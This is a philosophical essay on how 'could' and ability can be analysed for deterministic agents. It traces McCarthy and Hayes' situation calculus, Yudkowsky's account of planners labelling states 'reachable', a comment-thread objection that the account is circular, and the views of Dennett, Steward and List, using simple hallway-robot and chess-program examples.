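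A combination safe raises the problem of knowledge more sharply. Some sequence of turns opens every combination safe, so if the break between person and environment is at the hands, everyone can open all of them. McCarthy and Hayes dealt with this in a second notation, the situation calculus, in which result(*p*, σ, *s*) is the situation that follows when person *p* carries out strategy σ in situation *s*. For a safe with a key lock, they can write that if *p* is at the safe and has a key that fits, using the key results in an open safe. A combination safe requires no such object, so anyone who dials the right combination opens it.

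They therefore introduced the idea of a *feasible* strategy, one that a person has the knowledge and abilities to carry out. "Dial the combination" may not be feasible for *p*, because he may not know the combination. "Dial what you take the combination to be" is feasible as long as he has some idea of it, though it may not open the safe. To say that he knows the combination, they write:

idea-of-combination(*p*, safe, *s*) = combination(safe)

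If a program has this equation and the rule that dialing the combination opens the safe, it can prove that *p* will open the safe by following a strategy feasible for him.

A strategy can also include getting the necessary knowledge. Someone who wants to talk to a friend can look up her number in the telephone book and then dial what he takes the number to be. When McCarthy and Hayes wrote out the premises for this, the conclusion did not follow until they added that he would still have a telephone after looking up the number and that she would still be at home. With *n* acts and *m* changeable facts, a program might need *mn* statements about what each act leaves unchanged. They called this the frame problem.

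Whether a strategy is feasible depends on how we describe it. If the combination is 34125, dialing 34125 and dialing the combination involve the same movements. A person who doesn't know the combination can follow a request to dial 34125, but not a request to dial the combination. The same distinction applies to Kenny's pack of cards, where the person can follow the strategy "take the seventh card" but not "take a red card". If "can" is to take account of knowledge, some sequence of acts must lead to the result, and the agent must have a description of those acts that it can follow using the information it has.

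For a computer program, McCarthy and Hayes list three things that "it can achieve π" might mean:

- There is a subprogram that would achieve π, and there is room for it in memory. The program may have no information about it.
- Such a subprogram exists, and the information in memory implies that it would achieve π, by a proof that the program is able to check.
- The program's usual problem-solving procedure would find the subprogram if π became one of its goals.

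A chess program may have a short forced win that lies just beyond the depth of its search. Someone who says that the program could have won may mean that the winning moves were open to it, that the rules in its memory implied that those moves win, or that its usual procedure would have found them. In this case, the first two claims are true and the third is false.

### Having choices and knowing about them

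McCarthy returned to the subject in 2000, writing that his aims were mainly technological and that he would not try to console people who find determinism distressing. He distinguished the set of results an agent can achieve in a situation from what the agent knows about that set. For example, a chess player may know from the newspaper's chess column that he has a checkmate in three moves but not yet have worked out how.

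Having choices in this sense has nothing to do with whether physics is deterministic. McCarthy observed that East Germany denied its citizens choices, not the kind of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

The chess programs McCarthy describes have many choices but very little information about them as a set, because they score the legal moves one at a time. Human players also consider the set as a whole. They call a position "cramped" if it has few moves that are not disastrous, and they try to cramp their opponent even when they have no other reason to think this will help. McCarthy wanted robots to have a similar capacity, so that a robot could conclude that it has too few choices and act to have more next time.

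He credited his motto, "I can, but I won't", to Sarah McCarthy at the age of four, and he thought that fairly simple computer systems could represent the same thing. His formal version is short. Slightly simplified, it has two rules:

- If an act *a* is possible in *s*, the agent can bring about Result(*a*, *s*).
- If the agent can bring about Result(*a*, *s*), and Result(*b*, *s*) is worse, the agent will not do *b*.

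Suppose a robot in the hall looks only one move ahead. It can go left or right because both acts are possible, so it can bring about being in the kitchen, on the left, or being in the store, on the right. The kitchen is worth less, so the robot will not go left. A program can derive both "I can go left" and "I won't go left" from these rules without contradiction, because the first depends only on which acts are possible and the second depends on what the results are worth. The rules don't specify which acts are possible, so the program must already have that information.

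McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divided choosing into two stages. The agent first works out the available acts and what each would lead to, using a theory that leaves open which act will happen. A further rule then selects the act with the preferred result. In his example, "greedy John" can do one act that leaves him with two million dollars or another that leaves him with one million. The theory of results alone does not imply that John will do either. If we add that he prefers more money and does what leads to the result he prefers, it follows that he takes the two million.

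An agent has free will in McCarthy's simple sense if it chooses in this way, whether or not it is aware of doing so. A tic-tac-toe program may compare the results of its moves, or it may look up each position in a table and play the move written there. The two programs could play identically, but only the one that compares has simple free will, because this kind of free will depends on how an agent works inside. By the 1969 definition, an agent's abilities depend on its position in the world. Both programs therefore have the same abilities, since the output lines of either could carry any legal move.

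McCarthy doubted that most animals choose like this and proposed an experiment on apes. An ape moves a lever that pushes a prize off a shelf to the left or to the right. The prize bounces off six baffles, which the ape can see, and ends up with either the ape or a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If an ape trained on 32 of them could then succeed on the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy thought it would be reasonable to conclude that the ape was predicting where the prize would go. (He hoped that someone who worked with apes would try it.)

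### The label "reachable"

In *Possibility and Could-ness* (June 14, 2008), Yudkowsky began with the sentence "I could have decided not to rescue that toddler from the burning orphanage" and asked what state of the world it describes. Anyone can check that there are three apples on a table, but it is much less clear what to check to find out whether there could have been four. His challenge to explain "could" without its synonyms was meant to show this difficulty.

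Yudkowsky's answer starts with forward search. Each time a planner finds a route to a new state, it labels that state "reachable from START", and if the goal gets the label, the planner has a plan. He suggests that people know the label from looking at a maze and picking out the points they know how to get to. To the person looking, the label feels like "I can get there".

The planner's own acts have the label from the start, and anything else gets it only if those acts lead to it. You can throw a rock, and a thrown rock will break the window, so you can break the window. Yudkowsky warns the reader not to explain "you can throw a rock" by recalling how it feels to be able to throw one. A planner has to treat some acts as available, or it would have nothing to search through.

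A planner can have another label for states it has ruled out, and abstract reasoning can rule out many at once. In Yudkowsky's example, the task is to cover any one of three 24-cell boards with 12 dominoes. He colors the cells grey and yellow so that every domino must cover one of each. Two of the boards have unequal numbers of grey and yellow cells, so a planner can rule them out without trying any arrangement. Similarly, an inventor can use a theorem of physics to dismiss all perpetual motion machines.

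According to Yudkowsky, the puzzle about free will arises when these two labels conflict. People hear that the world is deterministic and conclude that every act except one is impossible. They then feel they must apply the "ruled out" label to acts that their own planning has already labeled reachable. He thinks this confuses a mind's model of the world, which he calls the map, with the world itself, the territory. The probability of one half that people assign to a covered coin describes only what they know about it, and possibility, he says, is likewise in the map. His evidence is that nobody can say which arrangement of quarks makes it true that there could have been a fourth apple, and that the question is even harder in a world with apples and tables but no agents.

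McCarthy and Hayes had come close to this view. They noted that an act which will not occur does not lead to any definite situation. If we ask a man how he would feel tonight if he were going to challenge someone to a duel tomorrow, he may answer that he can't imagine the state of mind in which he would do it. His feelings would depend on whether the words came out as though someone else controlled his voice or he had taken a drug that made him belligerent. McCarthy and Hayes concluded that result(*p*, σ, *s*) has a value only in certain representations of the world and not in the world itself. They regarded this as a blemish on their formalism, whereas for Yudkowsky it is part of the solution. They also thought that facts about the world make some representations better than others. Yudkowsky could accept this, because a label that belongs to the map can still be right or wrong about the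 territory.

Yudkowsky cites no psychological research showing that human brains keep such labels. He argues from what any planner would need. His standard of success, set earlier in *Dissolving the Question*, is that a question is fully dissolved only if no feeling of an unanswered question is left. This standard is a useful warning against stopping too soon, but meeting it is weak evidence for a theory, because people also stop feeling puzzled when they accept a wrong explanation.

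### Why a chooser works out results it will not bring about

Yudkowsky describes a decision program as reasoning in these steps:

1. Suppose the output of this program were A. Then X would follow.
2. Suppose the output of this program were B. Then Y would follow.
3. Y ranks above X.
4. So return B.

The program cannot skip step 1, even though the supposition there is false, because only the comparison in step 3 establishes that A loses. To consider only "right", the robot would already need to have established that the yard is worth 4 and not 12. Yudkowsky says steps 1 and 2 together are the proper meaning of "I could do either X or Y".

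This reasoning applies to agents that compare consequences at the time they choose, and many things that act do not. McCarthy suspected that a frog simply flicks out its tongue when it sees a fly. He also mentioned programs by Ken Thompson that play chess endings with five or fewer pieces by looking up the position in a table. For these programs, the comparison may have happened earlier, when somebody computed the table. Even an agent that compares consequences need not trace the consequences of every act separately, as the dominoes show.

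In *The Ultimate Source*, published a day later, Yudkowsky attributes the feeling of freedom to the agent labeling all its options "reachable" while not knowing which one it will choose. He denies that this ignorance requires the laws of physics to leave the choice undetermined, just as a blank space on a map does not mean that the land there is blank. If the laws did make people's decisions random, he argues, people could hardly claim to control them.

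### "I could jump" and "I could jump, if I wanted"

The essay contains two readings of "I could jump off that cliff", and Yudkowsky recommends the conditional one, "I could jump, if I wanted". A commenter, Robin Z, told him that his position was almost exactly what philosophers call classical compatibilism, and the conditional reading is very close to Moore's analysis. But it still contains the word "could". Austin had pointed out that "she can if she chooses" implies that she can, so the "if" does not explain the "can". To meet Yudkowsky's own challenge, the sentence would have to be "I would jump, if I wanted to". Elsewhere in the essay he writes "if I chose to", but he had also ruled out the word "choose".

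He also allows a reading on which "I could jump" is true without any "if". Jumping is one of the agent's primitive actions, so it has the label from the start, whatever the agent wants.

The flat reading and the conditional with "chose" give different answers for the robot with the faulty program. "It would go left, if it chose to" is true of both that robot and the normal one. But the faulty program deletes "left" from its list before it compares the acts. If the list it actually compares is the one that counts, "left" never has the label, and "it could go left" is false on the flat reading. The flat reading can therefore distinguish the two robots, although it is simpler than the conditional and leaves out the agent's choice. The conditional with "wanted" can also distinguish them, if wanting to go left means valuing the yard most, because the faulty program returns "right" whatever the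 rooms are worth.

On either reading, someone could do a thing that it is impossible he will do. Yudkowsky's example is a man whom he calls NonSuicidalGuy, standing at the edge of a cliff. On the flat reading, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Jumping is among the acts that the man's planning starts from. So he could jump.
2. His brain works in such a way that it will never select jumping.
3. If the world is deterministic, the past and the laws of nature fix how his brain works and what it selects. So it is impossible that he will hit the ground.

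The conclusion of step 1 comes from a model that treats his acts as open and leaves out how he chooses between them, while the conclusion of step 3 comes from a model that includes his brain. They would contradict each other only if "could" and "impossible" referred to the same model. The conditional reading also avoids the contradiction, because he would jump if he wanted to, even though the past and the laws rule out his wanting to.

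Yudkowsky says that "I could jump" is true from the man's own point of view, while "it is impossible that I will jump" is true for every observer, including the man. He adds that we could define "could" relative to the agent who would perform the act, so that other people can also truly say that the man could jump. He advises using this definition consistently, since "could" also has an epistemic sense. If the man is certain that he will never jump, he can still say that he could, even though he can't say in the epistemic sense that he might.

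### An ability and a judgment

McCarthy and Hayes define an ability that a machine has, while Yudkowsky explains a judgment that a machine makes about what it can do. A machine may judge that it has an ability it lacks. Suppose a third robot cannot turn left because a wheel is jammed, but its model of the hall does not record this. The robot may still judge that it can turn left.

| Robot | Can it get to the kitchen, as McCarthy and Hayes define "can"? | Does its planner label the kitchen reachable? |
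| --- | --- | --- |
| Works normally | Yes | Yes |
| Program deletes "left" | Yes | No |
| Wheel is jammed, but the model does not record this | No | Yes |

When we cut the jammed robot's line and send "left", it doesn't get to the kitchen. Its planner still labels the kitchen reachable, because "left" is on its list of acts and its transition function maps "left" to the kitchen. If the robot reported this label as "I can get to the kitchen", Yudkowsky's account would explain why it said so, but the statement would be false.

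The two accounts overlap, because McCarthy and Hayes also discuss the judgment. They say that because a program has not computed in advance what it will do, it is appropriate for it to consider that it can do anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve. This argument defends the judgment only while the program is still deciding, whereas their definition makes "I could have gone left" true afterwards as well. McCarthy later explained the sensation of free will much as Yudkowsky would. McCarthy thought it arises because the mechanism that generates the choices uses a theory that leaves the outcome open, and because the agent can observe the stage at which it has identified its choices but not yet selected one. Yudkowsky mainly adds an explanation of why determinism then seems to threaten the judgment.

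Yudkowsky addresses when the judgment is correct. He writes that could-ness is what it feels like to have found a chain of actions that *would* lead to the state in question if one output them. The jammed robot has found no such chain, because outputting "left" would not take it to the kitchen. So it has the label without the fact that the label is supposed to record. That fact is roughly what McCarthy and Hayes define, with the break at the planner's output.

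## The objection that reachability presupposes possibility, 2008

In a comment on *Possibility and Could-ness*, a reader posting as Joseph Knecht objected that "reachable" only means "possible to reach", so Yudkowsky had broken his own rule against explaining "could" with its synonyms. Knecht insisted that this was more than a complaint about vocabulary, because if we can't tell which states are reachable without already knowing what is possible, the planner does not explain possibility and the puzzle about determinism remains.

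### Knecht's regress

Knecht thought that possibility is the general notion and reachability is one variety of it. A thing may be able to exist, and a person may be able to imagine it, do it or reach it, but all of these use the same word "able". Knecht's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A planner's search divides states into two sets: those it labels "reachable" and the rest.
2. The only difference between the sets is that it is possible to get to the states in the first and not to those in the second.
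3. If we explain this possibility as the result of another search, the same question arises about that search.
4. This can't go on forever, so there must be a base case that doesn't come from a search.
5. Whatever supplies the base case is what possibility really is, and the search only builds on it.

Knecht allowed that the base case might be built into human brains. But then an account of possibility would have to describe that built-in thing instead of the search. The phobia case led to a similar regress, because each added "and she could have chosen to" contained another "could" to explain.

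### Marking things "fizzbin"

Yudkowsky replied that he had explained how to compute the label, so its name did not matter. He suggested calling it "fizzbin" and gave the rule again:

- Mark every act on the list "fizzbin".
- Mark the reliable consequences of anything fizzbin as fizzbin too, and keep track of the acts along the way.
- If the goal gets the mark, output the acts that led to it.

Suppose the robot in the hall has the goal of reaching the yard. It marks "left" and "right", then the kitchen and the store, then "forward" and the yard, and it outputs "left, forward". (The rule needs a starting state, which Yudkowsky's wording leaves out, because what follows from an act depends on where the robot is.) No step uses the concept of possibility, and the transistors or neurons that carry out the steps need no alternatives of their own.

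Knecht was right that the new name proves nothing by itself, since anyone can rename "possible" too. The test is whether someone could follow the rule without already understanding possibility. In arithmetic, "12 is divisible by 3" means that some whole number multiplied by 3 gives 12, though it sounds like a statement about what somebody is able to do to 12. The number is 4, whether or not anybody ever does the division. In the same way, "the yard is reachable" means that a sequence of listed acts leads to the yard. The sequence "left, forward" exists as a mathematical object even if the robot never performs it. No such sequence exists for the cellar, so step 2 of Knecht's argument is false.

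Knecht tried again with the new name, arguing that under the rules it is still possible to label some states "fizzbin" and impossible to label others that way. Another commenter, Nick Tarleton, answered that the program is deterministic, so some things get the label and others don't. Tarleton is right, because by Knecht's reasoning even "divisible by 3" would depend on an unexplained notion of possibility, since it is possible to put some numbers in that class and impossible to put others there.

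The regress is a better argument, because the rule does need a base case. But a base case can be quite different from the thing it helps to define. For example, an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor. Parenthood is the base case here, but it isn't the same as ancestry, since your great-grandmother is your ancestor but not your parent. The definition would be circular only if we needed to know what an ancestor is to explain what a parent is. So Knecht has to show that what the planner starts with already contains possibility in some disguised form.

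Yudkowsky offered his own comparison, in which a shepherd puts a pebble in a bucket whenever a sheep leaves the fold and takes one out whenever a sheep returns. When the bucket is empty, he knows that all the sheep are home. We can describe this system without using the word "number", even though the shepherd is in effect using the bucket to count sheep. Richard Hollerith, another commenter, asked whether Knecht would call the pebble explanation circular too. Knecht accepted the explanation because it relies only on a match between two groups of things. The bucket is right when these groups match, with one pebble for each sheep outside. The fizzbin rule specifies how to assign the mark but not what the mark has to match.

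### Which mark is the mark of possibility?

A commenter called constant pointed out that a program can attach many labels, so an account of "could" must specify which of them corresponds to possibility. A mark called "fizzbin", for example, might record which rooms need sweeping. A mark is connected with "could" by how the program assigns and uses it. The program marks the listed acts first, then their consequences, and uses the marks to determine which plans to consider.

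Marks other than reachability also deserve the name "possible". A reader of *Grasping Slippery Things*, which Yudkowsky posted three days after his essay on could-ness, proposed that "X is possible" means "I ran a simplified simulation of X and it produced no error." The reader applied this to "the billionth digit of pi could be zero." No action can change that digit, so a planner's search would never mark it as reachable. But someone who imagines calculating pi to a billion places leaves out the details that would determine the digit. They know only that the result will be *some* digit, so zero produces no error.

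This is a good account of the epistemic sense of "could", but it works less well as an account of ability because it implies that people lose options as simulations of them improve. The reader accepted that a simulation detailed enough to include a person's neurons might show which act she will choose, and that her doing anything else would then produce an error. The planner's mark does not depend on ignorance of what the agent will do. An engineer who knows that the robot will go right can still compute its reachable set, which will still include the kitchen.

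### "Realizable"

Yudkowsky had himself criticized Brandon Reinhart for the fault that Knecht found in Yudkowsky's account. Reinhart took up the challenge before reading Yudkowsky's answer and proposed that "could" refers to the set of "realizable" worlds that follow from a starting world A under the physical laws *f*. "I could have turned left at the fork" then refers to the realizable worlds in which he turned left, while "I could have started a nuclear war" may refer to none. In *Grasping Slippery Things*, Yudkowsky objected that "realizable" was just "could" again. The symbols made the definition look exact, but "realizable" was undefined and needed the same explanation as "could".

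Knecht asked why "reachable" should get better treatment than "realizable". The commenter Cyan replied that Reinhart had put realizability in the world, whereas Yudkowsky had put reachability in the map. This is a real difference, because we can explain how a label gets onto a map without settling whether anything in the world corresponds to it. But the reply doesn't fully answer Knecht, since a definition of something in the map can also be circular.

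A more useful test is to delete both words. Without "realizable", Reinhart's account applies the laws to the starting world and collects whatever results, which is no more circular than Yudkowsky's rule. But, as Reinhart noticed, if the laws contain no randomness and no special mechanism for free will, only one world results. If he actually turned right at the fork, he could not have turned left. The account therefore gives only the strict physical sense of "could". To include the left turn, "realizable" would have to add something that the laws don't supply, and then Yudkowsky's complaint is justified. Without "reachable", Yudkowsky's rule still gives several futures, because it starts from a list of acts.

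### Three places where possibility might enter

A planner's model contains a list of states, a list of acts and a transition function. The account is circular only if one of these depends on a prior notion of possibility.

David Lewis made a charge like Knecht's in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). Philosophers often explain "possibly *p*" as "*p* is true in some possible world". Lewis held that all these worlds are as real as ours. Most philosophers found this incredible, and some proposed replacing the worlds with complete and consistent sets of sentences, each describing a way for everything to be. Lewis objected that a set is "consistent" in the required sense only if its sentences *could* all be true together. Logic alone does not rule out a particle that is both positively and negatively charged, so whoever compiles the sets must already know that such a particle is impossible. He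 concluded that substitutes of this kind rely on primitive modality, a notion of possibility that they leave unexplained.

A planner's states are also descriptions, so the same problem might arise. Suppose the robot's model has a separate yes-or-no entry for whether the robot is in each of the five rooms. These entries have 32 combinations, and only five of them put the robot in exactly one room. The other 27 are nonsensical, but they can stay in the planner's list without harm. The robot starts with a "yes" for the hall alone, and each move changes one "yes" to "no" and one "no" to "yes", so the search never marks a state in which the robot is in two rooms or in none.

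Lewis also wanted more than a planner needs, since he was asking for an account of every truth about what is possible, including truths that have nothing to do with anybody's acts. The planner's mark applies only to things that the listed acts lead to, so it doesn't explain what we mean when we say there could have been a fourth apple in a world without agents, unless we imagine somebody there to put it on the table.

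Suppose a programmer mistakenly adds "fly" to the robot's list of acts and specifies that flying leads to the roof. The search then marks the roof as reachable. We would naturally say that "fly" doesn't belong on the list because the robot can't fly, but then the list seems to depend on a notion of ability.

The programmer can avoid this by listing signals instead of achievements, much as McCarthy and Hayes did. "Fly" becomes "send signal 3 to the motors". No motor responds to signal 3, so the transition function should specify that a robot in the hall stays in the hall. Whether the robot can fly then depends on what follows from a signal. The list needs to contain only the signals that the program compares, and an engineer can read these off the code without asking what the robot can do.

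This also answers Knecht's suggestion that the base case may be built into us. The robot has a built-in list and a rule for using it, and neither is a sense of possibility. The claim is more speculative for people, because nobody can print out the list that a person's brain starts from. Someone may still ask whether the robot can send "left" at all, when its program is certain to send "right". Yudkowsky replied that we need not interpret the listed acts as physically possible, since all but one of them will never happen. That reply is enough if we only want to explain how the mark gets there, but it doesn't establish that the robot really could have gone left.

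The transition function in the robot's model has an entry that maps "hall" and "left" to "kitchen". In the computer's memory, this is just a pairing of symbols. But the robot sends "right", so the entry can only be about what *would* have followed if it had sent "left".

Yudkowsky acknowledged this in the thread, writing that the labeling procedure uses the same "surgery on causal graphs" that people use to compute counterfactuals. The planner needs a model in which it can set one variable independently of its usual causes and work out what values other variables would take. He pointed out that this is a well-specified computation and that nobody has to read it as a claim about what is physically possible. He was right, but the explanation still depends on "would", which he could use without breaking his own rules because it was not among his nine forbidden words. Knecht was therefore wrong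 to think that the procedure relies on "possible", though it does rely on something closely related, as Knecht suspected.

### "If I wanted" and "if 1=2"

Knecht also objected to "if I wanted", which Yudkowsky had called the key phrase. If determinism is true, Knecht argued, someone who did not want to jump off the cliff could not have wanted to, so "if I wanted" introduces a supposition that has to be false, just as "if 1=2" does. On standard theories, a conditional with an impossible "if" clause is true whatever follows it. "If I wanted to, I would jump off the cliff" would be true, but so would "if I wanted to, I would jump to the moon", and neither would have anything to do with ability. A commenter called poke similarly complained that we might as well claim that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit if it wanted to, which amounts to saying that Mars could be somewhere else if Mars were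 different.

Yudkowsky conceded too much in his answer. The only difference he saw was that 1 obviously does not equal 2, whereas nobody knows which of her decisions is the determined one until she has made it. But this ignorance ends once she has decided, and people normally say "I could have jumped" afterwards.

Tarleton gave a better answer, which is that we can coherently imagine someone just like Knecht except that he doesn't want to save children from burning orphanages, but we can't coherently imagine that 1=2. A causal model makes the contrast more precise. The model of the robot has a variable for what the yard is worth. If we set it to 12 and leave the program alone, we can calculate that the program returns "left". The model has no similar variable for "1=2", and if we added "1=2" to the calculation, we could derive any result. The model also distinguishes the robot from Mars,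 because the robot's movements depend on its values, while Mars has no values that affect its position.

Knecht's comparison fits another part of the essay better. When a decision program supposes that its output is an act it will not return, the supposition is a counterpossible, so it contradicts mathematics as "1=2" does. We can't make sense of this supposition by changing the values, as we could with "if I wanted".

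### Slow searches and fast ones

A commenter on *Possibility and Could-ness*, posting under the name of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, worried that a slow, exhaustive search would give an agent more possibilities than a clever one. People also regard many acts as possible that they have never considered, such as jumping off a cliff in a clown suit. The commenter recommended talking about the agent's internal state space instead of its algorithms.

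The reachable set is the same for both kinds of search, since it depends only on the model. Suppose a delivery cart can move only east or south on a street grid with 11 junctions on each side. There are 184,756 routes from the northwest corner to the southeast corner. One program finds the shortest by tracing every route. Another computes the shortest route to each of the 121 junctions once, using the results for earlier junctions. The second program takes far fewer steps, but both use the same model, in which all 121 junctions are reachable.

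The answer requires a small change to Yudkowsky's psychological account. He describes the feeling of "I can get there" as the feeling of a label that the mind has already attached. Someone who has never thought about clown suits has attached no label to jumping in one, but if asked, she will immediately agree that she could. Presumably she consults her model when she hears the question, so she is reporting what a search of it would find, whether or not she had made that search before.

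It also follows that the absence of a mark is not evidence of impossibility, since a planner that stops early leaves many states unmarked without having shown anything about them. Yudkowsky's separate label for states the planner has ruled out helps here because applying it requires a proof, such as the coloring argument for the domino boards. A program that treats "not yet marked" as "ruled out" will label things impossible just because it hasn't worked out how to do them.

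### The locked door

A robot in working order can make the same mistake as the one with the jammed wheel. Suppose someone locks the kitchen door and the robot has no way of noticing. The robot marks the kitchen and the yard as reachable, compares the yard with the store, and goes to the store as usual, without ever touching the kitchen door. Its memory and movements are the same as on a day when the door is unlocked, so the mark on the kitchen has the same causes and effects on both days. But the mark is correct only when the door is unlocked, so its correctness must depend on something other than the labeling procedure.

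Cyan made much the same point about people. Somebody may label a state reachable when it is physically impossible to bring about, and this causes many accidental injuries and deaths. Cyan added that human labels correspond to reality at all only because of evolution. People who often misjudged which ledges they could jump to would have left fewer descendants, so natural selection may well explain why our labels are usually right, but it doesn't explain what it is for a label to be right.

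The difference between the two days is the position of a metal bolt, an ordinary fact about the world. The commenter Tom McCabe gave a similar answer to Yudkowsky's question about the fourth apple. He said there could be a fourth apple if the table is an ordinary one, but not if someone has wired it to a detonator that will set off ten kilograms of explosive when anything more is put on it. McCabe admitted that this works only if we exclude starting conditions in which someone has disabled the detonator. Likewise, the kitchen is out of reach only if we exclude cases in which somebody has given the robot a key.

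With determinism assumed, three standards for the robot's mark give these results:

| The mark on the kitchen is right if... | Door unlocked | Door locked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| some sequence of listed acts leads there in the robot's own model | Right | Right |
| the actual past and the laws of nature allow the robot to get there this time | Wrong | Wrong |
| the robot would get there if it sent "left" | Right | Wrong |

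Only the third standard matches what we would ordinarily say about both days, and it is close to Yudkowsky's own description of could-ness, which also contains the word "would". It may still need refining, because a complete standard would have to specify whether a lucky success counts. Kenny's card player, for example, would get a red card if he took the seventh card, but he doesn't know which card to take.

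The shepherd can check the pebbles by comparing the bucket with the sheep outside. The robot's mark is harder to check because the robot never goes to the kitchen, so there is no arrival to compare it with. An engineer can send "left" by hand on another day and watch what happens, but this is only evidence about what would have happened today, and it is misleading if someone has locked the door since.

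### An account of the judgment, and what it leaves out

Late in the exchange, Knecht concluded that he had mistaken the essay's purpose and that Yudkowsky was only describing what people generally mean by possibility. The fizzbin reply succeeds as an account of why agents *judge* that they could do several things. It describes a procedure that a deterministic machine can carry out, that does not use the judgment it is supposed to explain, and that is useful to any agent that plans by comparing acts. But the reply does not supply a standard for when the judgment is correct. The best candidate is about what would happen, so Yudkowsky also needs an account of "would".

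That account must not depend on possibility, or it will be circular in the way Knecht describes, only less directly. This rules out Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, at least as a final explanation. For Lewis, "if the robot had sent 'left', it would have got to the kitchen" is true if, of the possible worlds where the robot sends "left", it gets to the kitchen in those most like ours. Explaining "could" in terms of "would" would therefore still rely on possible worlds.

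Timothy Williamson holds that our thought about possibility and necessity starts from counterfactual conditionals, which is the order Yudkowsky needs. *Williamsonian Modal Epistemology* argues for starting instead from statements of the form "*x* can *F*". If that is right about how people acquire these concepts, a child understands "I can reach the shelf" before she understands what would happen if she reached for it. This alone would not make the fizzbin procedure circular, because a programmer can still write it without using "can". But it would count against the claim that the human "could" comes from a computation that already contains "would".

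An example in *Mixed Reference* suggests how a statement about what would happen can be true even if there are no unrealized events for it to describe. There are two apples in one pile and three in another, and someone remarks that if we multiplied the numbers, we would get six. There aren't six apples on the table, but the remark is true because of both the actual apples and the rules of multiplication. It isn't pure mathematics, since taking an apple away would make it false. "If the robot sent 'left', it would get to the kitchen" may likewise be true because of the actual position of the bolt and a rule for calculating what follows from a signal.

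Everyone agrees on how to multiply, but it is much less clear how to calculate what follows from a signal the robot doesn't send. The calculation has to replace "right" with "left" and keep the door as it is. If it also keeps the robot's program and values as they are, it contradicts itself, because that program with those values produces "right".

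## Possibility at the level of the agent rather than of physics, from 2003

The jammed robot wrongly judged that it could reach the kitchen, so there must be some fact that makes such judgments true or false. Several philosophers have looked for this fact in the agent and its surroundings, described much more coarsely than a physicist would. Many slightly different physical situations fit the same coarse description, and the agent may act differently in some of them.

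### Two chess programs

Austin's golfer insisted that he could have holed the putt in the conditions exactly as they were. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), the philosopher Daniel Dennett answered that we learn nothing about what could have happened by considering only those exact conditions. One of his examples is a pair of deterministic chess programs that play each other many times on one computer. They vary their play with pseudo-random digits, which the computer generates by a fixed rule. In a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, Dennett and Christopher Taylor point out that restarting the computer therefore produces the same games again.

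Suppose a chess program loses a game without castling, and we ask whether it could have castled. Replaying the game from the same start only produces the same moves. Dennett's approach is to change the circumstances slightly, for instance by giving the program different pseudo-random digits, and see whether it castles in any of the resulting games. If it does, it could have castled. If its programmer forgot to include castling, it would never castle however many games we ran, and it would be a mistake to say that it could have.

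Taylor and Dennett (2010) formalize the idea in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*. In their simplest version, a world is a function that assigns 1 to each place and time where there is matter and 0 to the rest. "Possibly *p*" means that *p* is true in at least one world in some set X. In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 2)* (2010), a blog post about the article, each chess game counts as one world in X.

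The answer depends heavily on which worlds are in X. If X includes worlds where a hopeless golfer has had years of lessons, he could have holed the putt. If X includes only worlds exactly like ours just before the putt, and determinism is true, nobody who missed could have holed it. Taylor and Dennett recommend including only worlds quite similar to ours, and admit that logic alone does not settle which ones.

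Similarity to our world does not settle which worlds X should include either. On the day the kitchen door was locked, a world in which nobody had locked it would have been very similar to ours. If X includes that world, the robot could have got into the kitchen on a day when it was locked out. We have to keep the door locked and vary something else, and we need a reason for treating the door differently from the pseudo-random digits.

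### Avoidable and inevitable

Dennett also argued that determinism does not make everything inevitable. He used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that a simple rule turns on or off at each step. Enthusiasts build patterns in it that move out of the way of other patterns, or destroy them, or repair themselves after a collision. Nothing in the grid happens by chance, so Dennett could argue roughly as follows:

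1. Some deterministic worlds contain things that avoid harms.
2. Whatever something avoids is avoidable, which is to say that it isn't inevitable.
3. So in some deterministic worlds, not everything is inevitable.

Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, objects that people who think determinism makes everything inevitable mean everything that happens. A harm that a pattern avoids is no counterexample, because it never happens. Dennett needs the further claim that the harm could have happened instead of what did. He can support this by considering worlds slightly different from the actual one, but then "inevitable" also has two senses. What happened was not inevitable if we consider those similar worlds, but it was if we consider only worlds with the same laws and starting state.

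Dennett tried to rule out the stricter sense by pointing out that "inevitable" means "unavoidable", and asking "unavoidable by whom?" Steward replies that words are often used more broadly than their origins suggest. "Impossible" also comes from a verb meaning "to be able", yet we use it for impersonal states of affairs. This reply seems right, and it leaves Dennett with the weaker conclusion that there is *a* sense in which determinism doesn't make everything inevitable.

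Steward also objects to the way Dennett uses possible worlds. Suppose a duck quacked while Austin was putting. If he holes the putt in all similar worlds where the duck is quiet, then he *would* have holed it without the quack, and if he holes it in only some of them, he *might* have. Both differ from the claim that he *could* have, which credits him with an ability. The quack may even have made him try the putt, in which case he probably wouldn't have holed it if the duck had been quiet, though he could have. We could instead look for similar worlds where he *could* have holed it, but we would need still more worlds to find out whether he could have in those.

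A chess program that picks legal moves at random will castle in some games, and it may even beat a strong opponent. By Dennett's test it could have castled, which seems acceptable, but it also could have won, which gives it credit for a lucky game.

Steward's own view is that "Austin could have holed it" means he had an ability that made success likely on that occasion. To check this, we consider his skill, his form on the day, the length of the putt and the wind. These are facts about the actual world, and someone who ignores them can be wrong about what Austin could have done. But Steward says little about what an ability is beyond what it would probably have led to.

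Steward concludes that determinism conflicts with our everyday claims about what could have happened, so we would need a very good reason to believe it. She uses Dennett's definition, on which determinism means that exactly one future is physically possible. The conflict arises only if "possible" in this definition means the same as the everyday "could". Hoefer's definition requires only that the past and the laws entail the future, and she notes that her remarks may not all apply to such definitions.

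### Two levels of description

In 2014, the philosopher Christian List proposed a more principled way to decide what to hold fixed. We keep everything that our best theory of human agency would mention, including people's beliefs and desires and the ordinary objects around them, and let the microscopic details vary. In outline, the formal argument goes as follows:

- A physical history *h* has a complete physical state *h*(*t*) at each time *t*. If the laws are deterministic, two lawful histories that match up to some time also match at every later time.
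- A function σ takes each physical state to the agent-level state that it realizes. Many physical states can realize the same agent-level state, since many arrangements of molecules amount to a woman sitting in a chair.
- Two histories *h* and *h′* share an agent-level past at *t* if σ(*h*(*s*)) = σ(*h′*(*s*)) for every time *s* up to *t*.
- At *t* in history *h*, it is possible for the agent to do something if she goes on to do it in some lawful history that shares the agent-level past of *h* at *t*.

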